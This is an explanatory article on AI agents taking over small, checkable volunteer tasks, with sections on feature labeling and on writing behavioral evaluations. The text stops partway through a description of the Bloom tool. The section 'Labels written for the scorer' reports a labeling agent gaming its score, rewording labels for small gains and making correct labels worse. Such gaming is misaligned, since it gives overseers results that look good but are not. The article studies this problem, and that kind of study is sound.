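# AI automation of the small, checkable tasks once given to volunteers

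## Why small, checkable tasks suit both volunteers and language models

Many research and software projects rely partly on unpaid help. Astronomers ask the public to sort pictures of galaxies, mathematicians post lists of small results for anyone to prove, and maintainers of free software set aside easy bugs for newcomers. Some AI safety projects work the same way. These projects usually hand out *modular tasks*, pieces of work that one person can finish without knowing the rest of the project. Each project also needs a *checker*, which is the test, compiler, score or human reviewer that determines whether a finished piece is acceptable.

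Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do many of the small, checkable tasks once given to *volunteers*, unpaid contributors from outside a project's core team, some of them beginners and some experts. The models mostly work as *agents*, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Volunteers and agents have little in common as workers, but they suit the same tasks, largely because those tasks require little effort from the people who hand them out.

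### What makes a task fit for volunteers

Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, tried to explain how thousands of people could build an operating system without a boss assigning the work or a price attached to it. Benkler, a law professor, called the arrangement peer production and argued that it thrives under three conditions. The project has to be modular, so that people can work on separate pieces at different times without waiting for each other. Most of the pieces have to be small. Integration, which includes both keeping out bad work and merging good work into the finished product, has to take little effort.

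Small tasks suit volunteers because even a very weak motive is enough to do one. Somebody who would never give a project a month may well give it five minutes. Benkler's counterexample is the novel, which tends to become incoherent when many people write small parts of it. A mix of sizes is better still, since keener people can take bigger pieces. The pieces should also be easy to combine. If combining them takes a lot of work, whoever does it will want to own the result, and volunteers are less willing to contribute when they expect somebody else to profit.

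Benkler's clearest example is NASA's Clickworkers, a pilot project in which members of the public marked craters on maps of Mars. One software engineer ran it part-time, with occasional input from two scientists. In its first six months, more than 85,000 people visited the site, and the project recorded 1.9 million entries. Many of those were deliberate repeats, with several people marking the same crater and software averaging their marks. The averaged result was almost indistinguishable from the work of a geologist with years of practice. The project also threw out the marks of an art student who had drawn concentric circles for a class assignment. According to an early study, people who contributed only once did 37% of the work. A project can use such people only if teaching them and catching their mistakes both take almost no time.

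Volunteers also pick their own tasks. Benkler counted this as an advantage over firms, because people know more about their own talents and availability than a manager does. But people also misjudge themselves, so a project open to everyone needs a way to catch bad contributions. Practically every successful project of this kind uses peer review or a statistical method to filter them out.

### Why the same tasks suit a model

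Most of this also applies to language models, though partly for different reasons. Modularity helps because an agent typically starts a task with only the information it can get from its instructions and tools. It has no memory, for example, of a discussion about file formats from last year. This matters little if the task requires no knowledge of the rest of the project.

Small tasks help because each additional step is another chance to make an error. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can never recover from a mistake. It would finish a 20-step task about 67% of the time and a 100-step task about 13% of the time. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly, but they still do worse on longer tasks.

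An agent doesn't need motivation, so nobody has to keep its tasks short or pleasant. Volunteers choose their own tasks, but the person running an agent can assign it every open task on a list, including the ones it will get wrong. The results therefore depend more on the checker than they ever did in a volunteer project.

If a project has a quick, reliable checker, it can take work from strangers without knowing anything about them, because code that passes a thorough set of tests is useful whoever or whatever wrote it. An agent can also retry a failed task more times than most volunteers would. If the checker accepts a share *p* of the agent's attempts (the *pass rate*) and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a pass rate of 25%, that chance is 68% after four attempts and 94% after ten. The real figures are probably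 lower, since a model that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it the same way again.

Developers can also use a checker to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt the same task several times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to repeat more often what it did in the better-scoring attempts. In a simple version, an accepted attempt scores 1, a rejected one scores 0, and each attempt's weight in the adjustment is its score minus the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each accepted attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each rejected one −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Training therefore needs many tasks that the model sometimes passes, and a way to grade huge numbers of attempts without a person reading them.

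A list of small volunteer tasks with automatic tests is nearly a ready supply of training tasks for language models. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, similarly argues that a pipeline for generating evaluations could, with slight changes, also generate training environments. Evaluations are sets of tasks or conversations, with a scoring rule, that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. The post adds that it may be possible to build tasks whose answers a computer can verify even though no current model can solve them. If that is right, models should improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check, which are the kind that projects used to give volunteers.

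All of this depends on a reliable checker. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts. On a task the agent cannot do, twenty independent tries would give it a 64% chance of at least one pass. Training against such a test is worse, because it rewards the model for finding ways to pass without solving the problem. The same post therefore calls for measures of progress that hold up when a model is actively trying to game them, which are much harder to build than a test that catches honest beginners' mistakes.

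### What an accepted task costs the organizer

A rough formula shows when an organizer is better off with volunteers and when with a model. The organizer's cost per accepted task is

**C = (g + v)/p + s/n**

where *g* is the cost of one attempt, *v* the cost of checking it, *p* the pass rate, *s* the cost of training a contributor, and *n* the number of tasks each contributor completes before leaving. On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to get one that passes, and the organizer pays for all of them, failures included. The last term spreads the training over the tasks it buys.

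This example uses invented numbers, in minutes of the organizer's time. Volunteers attempt tasks for free (*g* = 0), and half their attempts pass. The organizer spends 120 minutes training each volunteer, who leaves after completing six tasks, so training adds 20 minutes per task. A quarter of the model's attempts pass, but the organizer writes its instructions once and reuses them indefinitely, so *s*/*n* is near zero. For the model, *g* is mostly the computing bill, converted into minutes.

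| Time to check one attempt (*v*) | Volunteers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 20 minutes | 4*g* |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes + 4*g* |
| 60 minutes | 140 minutes | 240 minutes + 4*g* |

If checking takes no time, the model is cheaper than volunteers as long as each attempt costs less than five minutes of the organizer's time. If each check takes ten minutes, the only difference in cost is the computing bill. If each check takes an hour, the model is much more expensive, because the organizer has to read four attempts for every good one, compared with two for volunteers.

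Time-consuming checking favors volunteers only while the model fails more often than they do. If the model's work also passed half the time, both would need two checks per accepted task. The checking time would then cancel out of the comparison, and the model would be the better choice whenever *g* was below ten minutes. If the model's work passed more often than the volunteers' did, time-consuming checking would count against the volunteers.

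The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of passing, that the checker is never wrong, that bad work takes as long to check as good work, that merging takes no time, and that volunteers never run out. The most important assumption is *g* = 0, which leaves out the volunteers' own time. That is correct if only the organizer's time counts. If everybody's time counts and each attempt takes a volunteer an hour, every figure in the volunteers' column rises by 120 minutes. The formula also leaves out whatever volunteers get out of the work, and it counts the time spent on training but not the benefit when a trainee later joins the core team.

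The terms also vary a lot between fields. For Clickworkers, *n* was often 1, so *s* had to be tiny, and averaging by software kept *v* close to zero. Automatic scores do some of the checking when people label a model's *features* (directions in its internal activity that each seem to stand for one concept) or *port* a benchmark (rewrite its code to run in another framework with the same results). In open-source software, *v* is mostly reviewers' time, which is scarce.

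### How often agents finish research tasks unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives detailed figures on *p* by estimating how often the company's agents complete the tasks its research staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main numbers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied even more with the kind of work than with its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model for its users (inference and serving).

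In the invented example, the model would take less time than volunteers at some of those pass rates and more at others. If a check still takes an hour, each accepted task takes 140 minutes with volunteers. With the model, it takes 240 minutes at a 25% pass rate, 130 at 46% and 76 at 79%, plus computing. The average success rate is therefore of little use to an organizer, who needs to know whether the model takes less time than volunteers on a particular kind of task. The answer can change within months.

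These numbers may not apply directly to a volunteer project. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that better choices about delegation, along with stronger models, could explain some of the gain. The success rates are also estimates. For an earlier set, published in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded uncertain cases. Over the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A volunteer project may have only one tired maintainer to intervene, rather than a lab's skilled staff.

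*g* is not trivial at this level of use either. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Few volunteer projects could pay that, though a small modular task needs far less computing than a day of frontier research.

AI models are clearly becoming more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on tests of public models by the independent evaluator METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

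### Role shift and role shrinkage

*Role shift* is the claim that when a model takes over volunteers' tasks, the volunteers move to other work, such as judging, auditing or looking for anomalies. The rival claim, *role shrinkage*, is that automation leaves fewer volunteers, or less for them to do.

Role shift implies that the number of active volunteers and their total hours hold roughly steady while the hours move from the automated tasks to reviewing and auditing. The same people should turn up in the new roles. Entry requirements will probably rise, since judging a whole benchmark usually takes more knowledge than fixing one item in it. Role shrinkage implies that the number of volunteers, their total hours, or both fall because the new work does not grow enough to replace the old. The number of newcomers should fall first, since the small tasks were their way in. Entry requirements do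 not distinguish the two claims very well, because a project can lose its volunteers whether or not its requirements rise.

Reviewing can become a larger share of volunteer work even if no one switches to it from small tasks. Suppose a project has 100 volunteers who each give two hours a week, 80 of them on small tasks and 20 on reviewing. If a model takes over most of the small tasks and 70 of the 80 leave, reviewing rises from 20% of volunteer hours to 67%. A survey of the remaining 30 people would find them mostly doing judgment work, although the same 20 people are reviewing as before. Researchers need total hours and records of individuals over time to tell whether volunteers changed roles or left.

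There is some evidence that people's roles are shifting in paid work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated aging scientific programs and much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying results. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI in white-collar jobs, found that employers expect growth in technical and oversight tasks, though their expectations are weak evidence about what will happen. OpenAI itself offers a small example of a helping role that both shifted and shrank. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. In September, OpenAI reported that attendance had declined during 2026 and that one team had stopped its sessions and put the time into other improvements.

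### How both can happen at once

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) supplies a mechanism. It starts from a puzzle about accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175% (Autor and Thompson, 2026, *Beyond Job Displacement*, a plainer account of the same research). Most economic theories suggest that the two groups should have fared alike.

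Their explanation assumes that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it, and that each worker in a job must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. The effect of automation on a job therefore depends on which tasks it removes. Software took over the accounting clerks' simpler work and left the problem-solving, which fewer people could do, so the job became less common and better paid. It took over the inventory clerks' harder work, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do.

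To test this, Autor and Thompson rated the expertise of tasks by how rare and specialized the words in their descriptions are. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and examined wages and employment in 303 occupations. As expected, rising expertise requirements went with higher wages and lower employment, while falling requirements went with the reverse. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations growing when they gained tasks and shrinking when they lost them.

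A volunteer project can be analyzed in the same way as an occupation. If models take its easiest tasks, less work remains and it is harder, and both effects reduce the number of volunteers. Those who stay do more expert work than before, so interviews with them will show role shift even though the membership list correctly shows role shrinkage. If models instead take the hardest part, for example by writing code in a specialized language from people's descriptions in English, more people qualify and the project could grow, provided it still has enough tasks for them.

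Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation, that accounting clerks became fewer because higher productivity satisfied the demand for their work. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand keeps growing strongly as costs fall. The explanation seems more plausible for volunteer projects than for accounting, since many such projects have a finite number of tasks, such as craters to mark, and need no more volunteers of any skill level once those are done.

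Unpaid work departs from Autor and Thompson's framework in other ways. When a paid job gets harder and qualified people become scarce, wages rise, and some people respond by training for it. A volunteer project can't raise wages. It can offer interest, company and credit, but auditing a machine's output may not be as much fun as doing the task was. Volunteer tasks are also bundled much less tightly. An accounting clerk whose easy tasks disappear still has a job made of hard ones, whereas a casual volunteer who did only easy tasks has no reason to stay. Because the tasks are modular, these volunteers can leave as easily as they joined, without anyone noticing. Even in paid work, Autor and Thompson point out, new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose expertise has lost its value.

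Volunteers have also learned by doing small tasks. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents an economic model of a stricter version of this arrangement, in which novices learn by working for experts and each expert hires one novice for every task that machines cannot do. If a job has ten tasks and machines go from handling four to seven, each expert goes from hiring six novices to three. An organizer who gives small tasks to a model saves the 20 minutes of training per task in the example above, but may later have nobody outside the core team who has learned enough to review anything.

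Unlike paid workers, people who lose a volunteer role lose no income, and they can move to another project the same evening. Those who leave a project may still be volunteering elsewhere, so a falling head count in one project is weaker evidence that volunteering is shrinking than layoffs are that an industry is shrinking.

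## Labeling the features inside language models

Labeling a feature is among the smallest of research tasks. A contributor reads a few dozen snippets of text on which the feature is active, works out what they have in common, and writes a short label such as "month names". Researchers used to do this by hand, and for a few months players of an online game helped them. Models now write nearly all the labels and usually check them too.

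### Why there are so many features

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each number belongs to a *neuron*. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so studying a layer one neuron at a time, by finding the text that makes each number large, often fails.

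A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that describes the same activity in a different way. Researchers train it to rebuild the list of numbers, *x*, by adding up a few items from a much longer list of directions:

**x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ**

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the strength of that direction at the current token. Training is meant to bring the sum close to *x* while keeping almost all of the *f*'s at zero. Each direction is a feature. Because a feature is active on only a small share of text, it is often easier to describe than a neuron.

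Autoencoders can produce a very long list of features to label. Those used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) have fewer than 60 features active at a time, but the largest ones for Google's Gemma 2 9B have about 131,000 features at each of the model's 42 layers, or 5.5 million in total. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 200 years of full-time work to label them. Each new model or autoencoder brings a new set of features, so the work, unlike marking craters, in practice never ends.

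### Scoring a label by simulation

Automatic labeling began with neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues noted that inspecting neurons by hand does not scale to networks with tens of billions of parameters. Atkinson and Feucht describe the method in *Automated Interpretability* (2024). The OpenAI researchers ran 50,000 snippets through the model under study and kept the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. They showed these to GPT-4, which wrote a short label. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4 only the label and some text, and it predicted how active the neuron would be at each token.

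The label's score is the correlation between the guessed and real activity. A perfect guess scores 1 and a useless one about 0. A stricter test replaces the real values in the model with the guessed ones and measures how much its output changes, but this was too expensive to run widely.

OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. GPT-4's labels were also worse than the ones people wrote. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges preferred the labels that scored well, which gave the score some support. But they also report the criticism that many of the best-scoring labels are extremely vague, which applies to much of the later work as well.

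### The Neuronpedia game

Automatic labels were weak enough that volunteers could improve on them. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, launched the website Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and turned labeling into a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles and a leaderboard. The game scored players' labels with OpenAI's simulation method. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

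That is a good result for amateurs. Half of their labels were no improvement, but a project with both sets of labels can keep whichever scores better, so the players still contributed.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 anyway, explaining that it served only one part of one research question, while Neuronpedia could be useful to many more researchers. The task had also grown. In notes on the funding site Manifund, Lin put the total at about 20,000 labels shortly before the change of plan. Then one collaborator, Joseph Bloom, uploaded a set of sparse autoencoders that needed about 295,000 feature pages, roughly fifteen times as many.

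Neuronpedia used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4, to label these features. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* described the results as "not currently amazing". Models took over this task from volunteers because they were faster, before they had clearly become better at it. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million labels.

Visitors to the new site could still test a feature on their own sentences, bookmark it, comment on it and add it to a shared list. The announcement invited them to look for interesting patterns and report bugs, and pointed anyone who wanted to work on autoencoders toward training programs. Since March 2025 outsiders have also been able to contribute code, which Lin encourages them to write with AI agents. Much of what replaced the game requires technical knowledge, which the game did not. Former players could have taken up any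 of these activities, but Lin's history gives no figures on how many did.

### How Delphi writes and checks a label

Delphi is the labeling pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. It has three steps.

1. Run a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their tests) through the model and its autoencoder, and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, show a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and have it write a short label.
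3. Give the label to a scoring model, which must use it to tell snippets that activate the feature from snippets that do not.

The choice of snippets in step 2 affects how good the label is. One feature responded most strongly to the word "buffer", but also to "buff" and "Buffy". When the labeling model was given only the strongest examples, it wrote a tidy label about buffers that left out the other words. Snippets from the whole range produced a clumsier label that scored much higher. For another feature, the wider sample led to a worse label. The strongest examples were clearly about food, but the labeling model missed that pattern in the wider sample and wrote something vague about prepositions and articles.

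Step 3 uses two main scores. In *detection*, the scoring model reads whole snippets and decides whether each one fits the label. If the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, the model should answer yes for a snippet about a tight end and no for one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *fuzzing*, certain words in each snippet are marked, and the scoring model decides whether they are the right words. It should answer no if the marked words in a snippet about football coaches are "about" and "men".

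Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply. One label, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It described the words that activate the feature well enough, but was no use for predicting the kind of sentence they appear in. A random label scores about 0.51 on either test. The median Delphi label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

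Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing a million labels with Delphi would cost $200. Running both scoring tests on those labels, with 100 snippets per label, would cost about $12,600, over sixty times as much. In the earlier cost formula, *v* is therefore far larger than *g*, but the total is still little more than a cent per feature. The older simulation method, in the version available to users of commercial models, costs around thirty times as much as either new test.

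The scores also roughly track human opinion. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted actual snippets, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection (1 would be perfect agreement).

### A manual check of fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne studied where this pipeline goes wrong during the Fall 2025 round of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. They took the first 50 features from one layer of a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared each Delphi label with one written by a person. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activity, be short, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

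Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates the feature, when the feature was about what the model would write next. Three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word label for a pattern that a person described in 14 words. The other two were simply wrong. One was "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in the letter u.

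Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these failures. It could look at weak as well as strong examples, write its own test sentences, and turn a feature up or down to see how the model's output changed. One feature seemed to be about the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, found that they did not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence instead. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times the estimated cost of writing a label with Delphi.

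For 27 features, they compared labels from Delphi, the agent, and human experts in the field. The experts could test prompts and adjust features on Neuronpedia. The table includes a third score, embedding, which uses a small model to measure whether a label is closer in meaning to snippets where the feature is active than to snippets where it is inactive.

| Score | Delphi's labels | Agent's labels | Experts' labels |
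|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Average of the three | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Features won, out of 27 | 13 | 13 | 1 |

At face value, these results mean experts with good tools are much worse at labeling than a cheap pipeline that guesses once from a set of examples.

### Why the careful labels scored badly

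One feature in the set responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi's label covered only that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. The human expert noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates it, but that label scored 59%.

If half of the test snippets were active, as in Paulo and colleagues' own tests, a score of 97.5% means that Delphi's label missed at most one active snippet in twenty. Leaving out "thus far" and "to date" therefore barely lowered the score, either because those phrases rarely appeared or because the scoring model accepted them as close enough. Including them lowered the score by nearly 40 points, probably because the scoring model misapplied the extra conditions.

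Other features followed the same pattern. A feature's strongest activations tend to look clean, but Parkhamchuk and Payne found that more than 98% of activations are weaker and much noisier. An expert who looks at the weaker activations adds qualifications to the label, which give the scoring model more to misapply. One expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, had held up in manual testing but scored about 30% on detection, well below chance.

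The inactive snippets are part of the problem too. The label "so far" does not distinguish "so far this year" from "so far away". A good test would include both phrases, but a random sample of text will seldom contain "so far away". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random snippets cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context. In such a test, being precise does little to raise a label's score.

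The experts' low scores probably have more to do with the scoring than with their labels. They were within two points of the machines on the embedding score, which does not require a model to apply the label as a rule, so almost all of their deficit comes from detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues also collected human labels for 100 features, which did about as well as the models' labels on detection and fuzzing, and better on simulation. People can evidently write labels that score well, but the experts in the SPAR experiment were writing to meet the five criteria instead.

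The expert labels are still open to criticism. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria themselves, and a label that a fairly capable reader misapplies has a real defect, even if it is accurate. The reader was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now more than a year old, and a stronger one might have followed the labels' qualifications. Twenty-seven features is also a small sample. A fairer test would ask people who don't know where the labels came from to use both to predict the feature's activity on snippets that include near misses.

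### Labels written for the scorer

The agent had the tools to write better labels than Delphi, and sometimes it did. Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", and the agent correctly traced it to nouns about television. But the agent could also see its scores as it worked. On one feature it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times for a 2% gain, without investigating any further. In several runs it reached a correct label partway through and then refined it into a worse one. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became increasingly like Delphi's, because those were the ones that scored well.

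A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. Enough attempts at an imperfect test will produce a high score, whether or not the label improves. Volunteers ranked by detection score would also adapt to the test, learning to write "so far" and nothing more.

The same incentive hid features that are mainly about the model's output. These made up about 15% of the features Parkhamchuk and Payne examined, and every automated method they tried mislabeled them. Delphi does not check which words a feature makes more likely. The agent could check but rarely did, because doing so was not rewarded in the scoring. For one such feature, a human expert's label said that it anticipates a next word related to applications, and this label scored 55% on detection. Delphi's label, which described the preceding text instead, scored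 85.5%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a good deal of progress on this problem in *From Input to Output* with a newer agent, DAFI. It writes one label for the text that activates a feature, another for the feature's effect on the output, and an account of how the two are connected. They scored the output label by how much of the feature's effect on word probabilities it covers, with a penalty for words that the feature makes less likely. DAFI averaged 66.7% on this measure, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method. Among features with reliable labels at both ends, the two labels differed in meaning for 70.7%, so a single label leaves something out for most features, not only for the 15%.

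DAFI's test of the input label is also harder to pass with a loose description. A model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some near misses that should not. If *A* is the share of the first group that activates the feature and *B* is the share of the near misses that don't, the score is 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*). Suppose "so far" always activates the feature, so *A* is 1, but half of the near misses are phrases like "thus far" that activate it too. Then *B* is 0.5 and the score drops to 0.67. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes another agent that tests labels on such matched pairs and reports several labels when a feature seems to have several meanings.

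DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, so labeling all 5.5 million features of Gemma 2 9B at that rate would take about 4 trillion. It makes more sense for the few features that a researcher cares about most. DAFI also revises its labels in response to its own scores, which is how the SPAR agent went wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore had a different model rescore the results, and it agreed with 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions on output labels. The human job was to check the scorer on a small sample. Two expert researchers rated DAFI's accounts of 40 features without seeing the scores, and they agreed with the automatic verdict 95.0% and 92.5% of the time.

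### Paying people to check labels

Crowd workers can also check labels. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to check automatic labels for neurons in two image-recognition networks. Each worker saw a label and 15 images, and selected the images that matched the label. The study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels, with 180 images per pair and three workers per image. It cost $2,160, or about 0.4 cents per judgment.

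The same study would have cost about $90,000 without two refinements. First, a cheap vision model picked out the most informative images, since a random sample might contain hardly any examples of a rare concept. Second, the researchers combined the workers' answers in a way that allowed for mistakes, since the workers were wrong about 23% of the time.

Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images. A worker is 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, times as likely to say yes if the concept is there as if it isn't. If two workers say yes and one says no, a majority vote would count the image as a match, but the probability that it is one is only 15%. Three yeses raise it to only 66%. By calculating these probabilities instead of counting votes, the project can use people who are wrong almost a quarter of the time, much as Clickworkers averaged casual marks to make a good crater map.

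The crowd's answers showed that recent labeling methods built on language models did no better than simpler ones, and that even the best method's labels had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what the neurons did. But the vision model could do most of this checking on its own, with an error only about 15% higher than that of the human study. Oikarinen and colleagues still regard human evaluation as the gold standard, though in their design a model selects the images and supplies a first guess at the answers.

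This is a much narrower job than auditing a whole model, and it suits beginners, since almost anyone can tell whether a photo contains a mountain goat. But the workers were paid and had been recruited as checkers, so the study is not evidence that people who once wrote labels have moved on to checking them. Neuronpedia's game is closer to such evidence. According to Lin's notes, its unpaid players wrote labels and also verified about 10,000 of them before the site dropped the game.

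## Writing evaluations of model behavior

Writing an evaluation is a bigger task than labeling features, which involves fewer decisions because the autoencoder supplies the list. Someone first has to choose what to measure, such as whether a model flatters its users, and decide what counts as flattery. They then write the test items, perhaps a hundred messages in which users show off bad business plans, and a scoring rule that turns the model's replies into numbers. Finally, someone has to check the score's *validity*, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that is merely polite might score as high as one that misleads people.

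### Crowdsourced evaluations

Google researchers opened BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, to anyone with an idea for one. Contributors chose their own subjects, wrote the items and decided how to score them. They submitted their tasks through the code-sharing site GitHub, where reviewers discussed them in public, and contributors whose tasks were good enough became co-authors of the paper. That paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), describes 204 tasks by 450 authors at 132 institutions.

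Humanity's Last Exam was narrower, because its organizers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, wanted closed questions at the limit of expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to its 2,500 questions (Texas A&M, 2026). According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to everyone whose question they accepted. At most 550 questions could earn money, so most accepted questions earned only co-authorship.

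The organizers first tested every submitted question automatically on leading models and, as the University of Sydney (2026) explains, rejected any that a model could answer. Expert reviewers then screened the rest. When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% and GPT-4o scored 2.7%.

METR paid for much longer tasks, because it wanted to measure what agents can do on their own. Each task had to take a professional more than two hours, preferably at least six, and METR hoped some would take more than twenty. In early 2024, it offered a 10% chance of $200 for an idea that it developed into a full specification, $200 for a specification, and three times the cost of having a professional do the task for a working, tested version. A ten-hour task at $100 an hour therefore earned $3,000 before bonuses.

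Someone other than its author had to work through each task first, checking for ambiguous instructions, missing files and accidental shortcuts. METR expected this to take a substantial share of the labor, and called quality assurance the main difficulty in assessing submissions. METR paid contributors enough that they were not really volunteers. It also offered them acknowledgment in its paper, possible co-authorship and a faster route through its hiring process.

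### Faulty questions that get past the filter

Rejecting every question that a model can answer raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, because even good models are marked wrong on those and the filter keeps them. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and probably none of the faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. If the models could solve 98% of the sound questions, 72% of the remaining questions would be faulty.

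Reviewers can catch some of these, but many remained in Humanity's Last Exam. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark's 202 text-only physics questions. An initial run marked 98 of them as failures. The auditors attributed 86 of those failures to the benchmark, four to the grader and only eight to the model. If the other 104 answers were right, the model scored 51% by the official answers and 93% on the sound questions.

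A second check found fewer faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Its sample differed because it included only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had a single exact answer. Even at this lower rate, a model that got all of the physics right would score only about 84%.

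Models can help find suspect benchmark questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. In three examples printed in the study, the models agree on an answer other than the official one, which may mean the questions are defective, but no clinician has ruled on them. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, seventeen groups with experts in the field reviewed a shuffled list of the 20 hardest and 20 easiest questions and identified possible faults in many of the hardest. This kind of auditing takes about as much expertise as writing the questions did.

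### From written items to simulated conversations

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had a model write the test items. Many items were statements that the model under test could agree or disagree with. To measure a desire for power, for example, one model wrote statements that a power-seeking person would accept and others that such a person would reject, and a second model helped filter out statements that fit their labels poorly. The researchers made 154 datasets with methods like this. Crowd workers who checked the items rated them highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

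This was a good check on the items, but it covered only part of their validity. The workers confirmed that agreeing with a statement sounds like wanting power. A model that agrees may still behave well when given a company's passwords, and one that disagrees may misuse them. Newer tools therefore put the model in a simulated situation and record what it does.

Two of the best-known tools come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One is *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which turns a written description of a behavior into a complete evaluation in four stages. One example behavior is "delusional sycophancy", in which a model goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of offering a more grounded view.

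1. *Understanding.* An agent reads the researcher's description, along with any example conversations, and writes a fuller account of the behavior and why it matters.
2. *Ideation.* The agent invents scenarios that might bring the behavior out. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user and the instructions that the *target*, the model under test, will receive.
3. *Rollout.* An agent plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use, adapting as the conversation develops. The conversations about delusions last five turns.
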